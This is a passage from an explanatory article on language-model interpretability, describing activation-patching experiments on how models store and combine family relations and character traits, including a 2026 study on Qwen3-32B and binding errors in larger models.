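This is the best evidence so far that the model's state is coherent, since one substitution changes a person's mother and daughter at once. The researchers also tested when the model works out who the grandmother is. They kept the original first statement and transplanted everything from the second statement onwards from a text that began "Alice has mother Beth". If the model had already worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, the transplant would have carried that relation over. In most cases, the answers matched the original first statement instead. The model mainly stores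 the links it has read and combines them when a question requires it, although some family-tree results showed signs that it combined them earlier.

So the consistency comes from combining the same links each time, and it can be broken. The model uses one set of stored vectors to find a person's place from their name, and another to find a name from a place. Changing the vectors that link Alice's place to her name created a false memory that worked in only one direction. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. Nothing in the model's state corrected this contradiction.

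A model that has read a fact also can't always use it to answer questions. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters in a row and trained probes on its vectors. At the tokens describing one character, the probes could identify both that character's trait and the previous character's, which was encoded along a separate set of directions. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors for Bob's sentence also encode that Alice is tall.

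The model uses this second copy for some purposes and not for others. By patching the vectors in Bob's sentence, the researchers could change the model's answer about who came after Alice. Changing the previous character's trait there could also make the model report a conflict between neighbours. But patching those vectors had almost no effect on whether the model answered that anyone was tall, or on the name it gave for the tall person. For those questions, the model used the vectors in Alice's own sentence, even though a probe would have found the fact in both places.

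Some sentences require a model to link two people to the same word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when the same facts came in four separate sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handled the original version too, by an unidentified mechanism. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model that reasons in writing could avoid the difficulty by first splitting the sentence into separate statements, one for each person.
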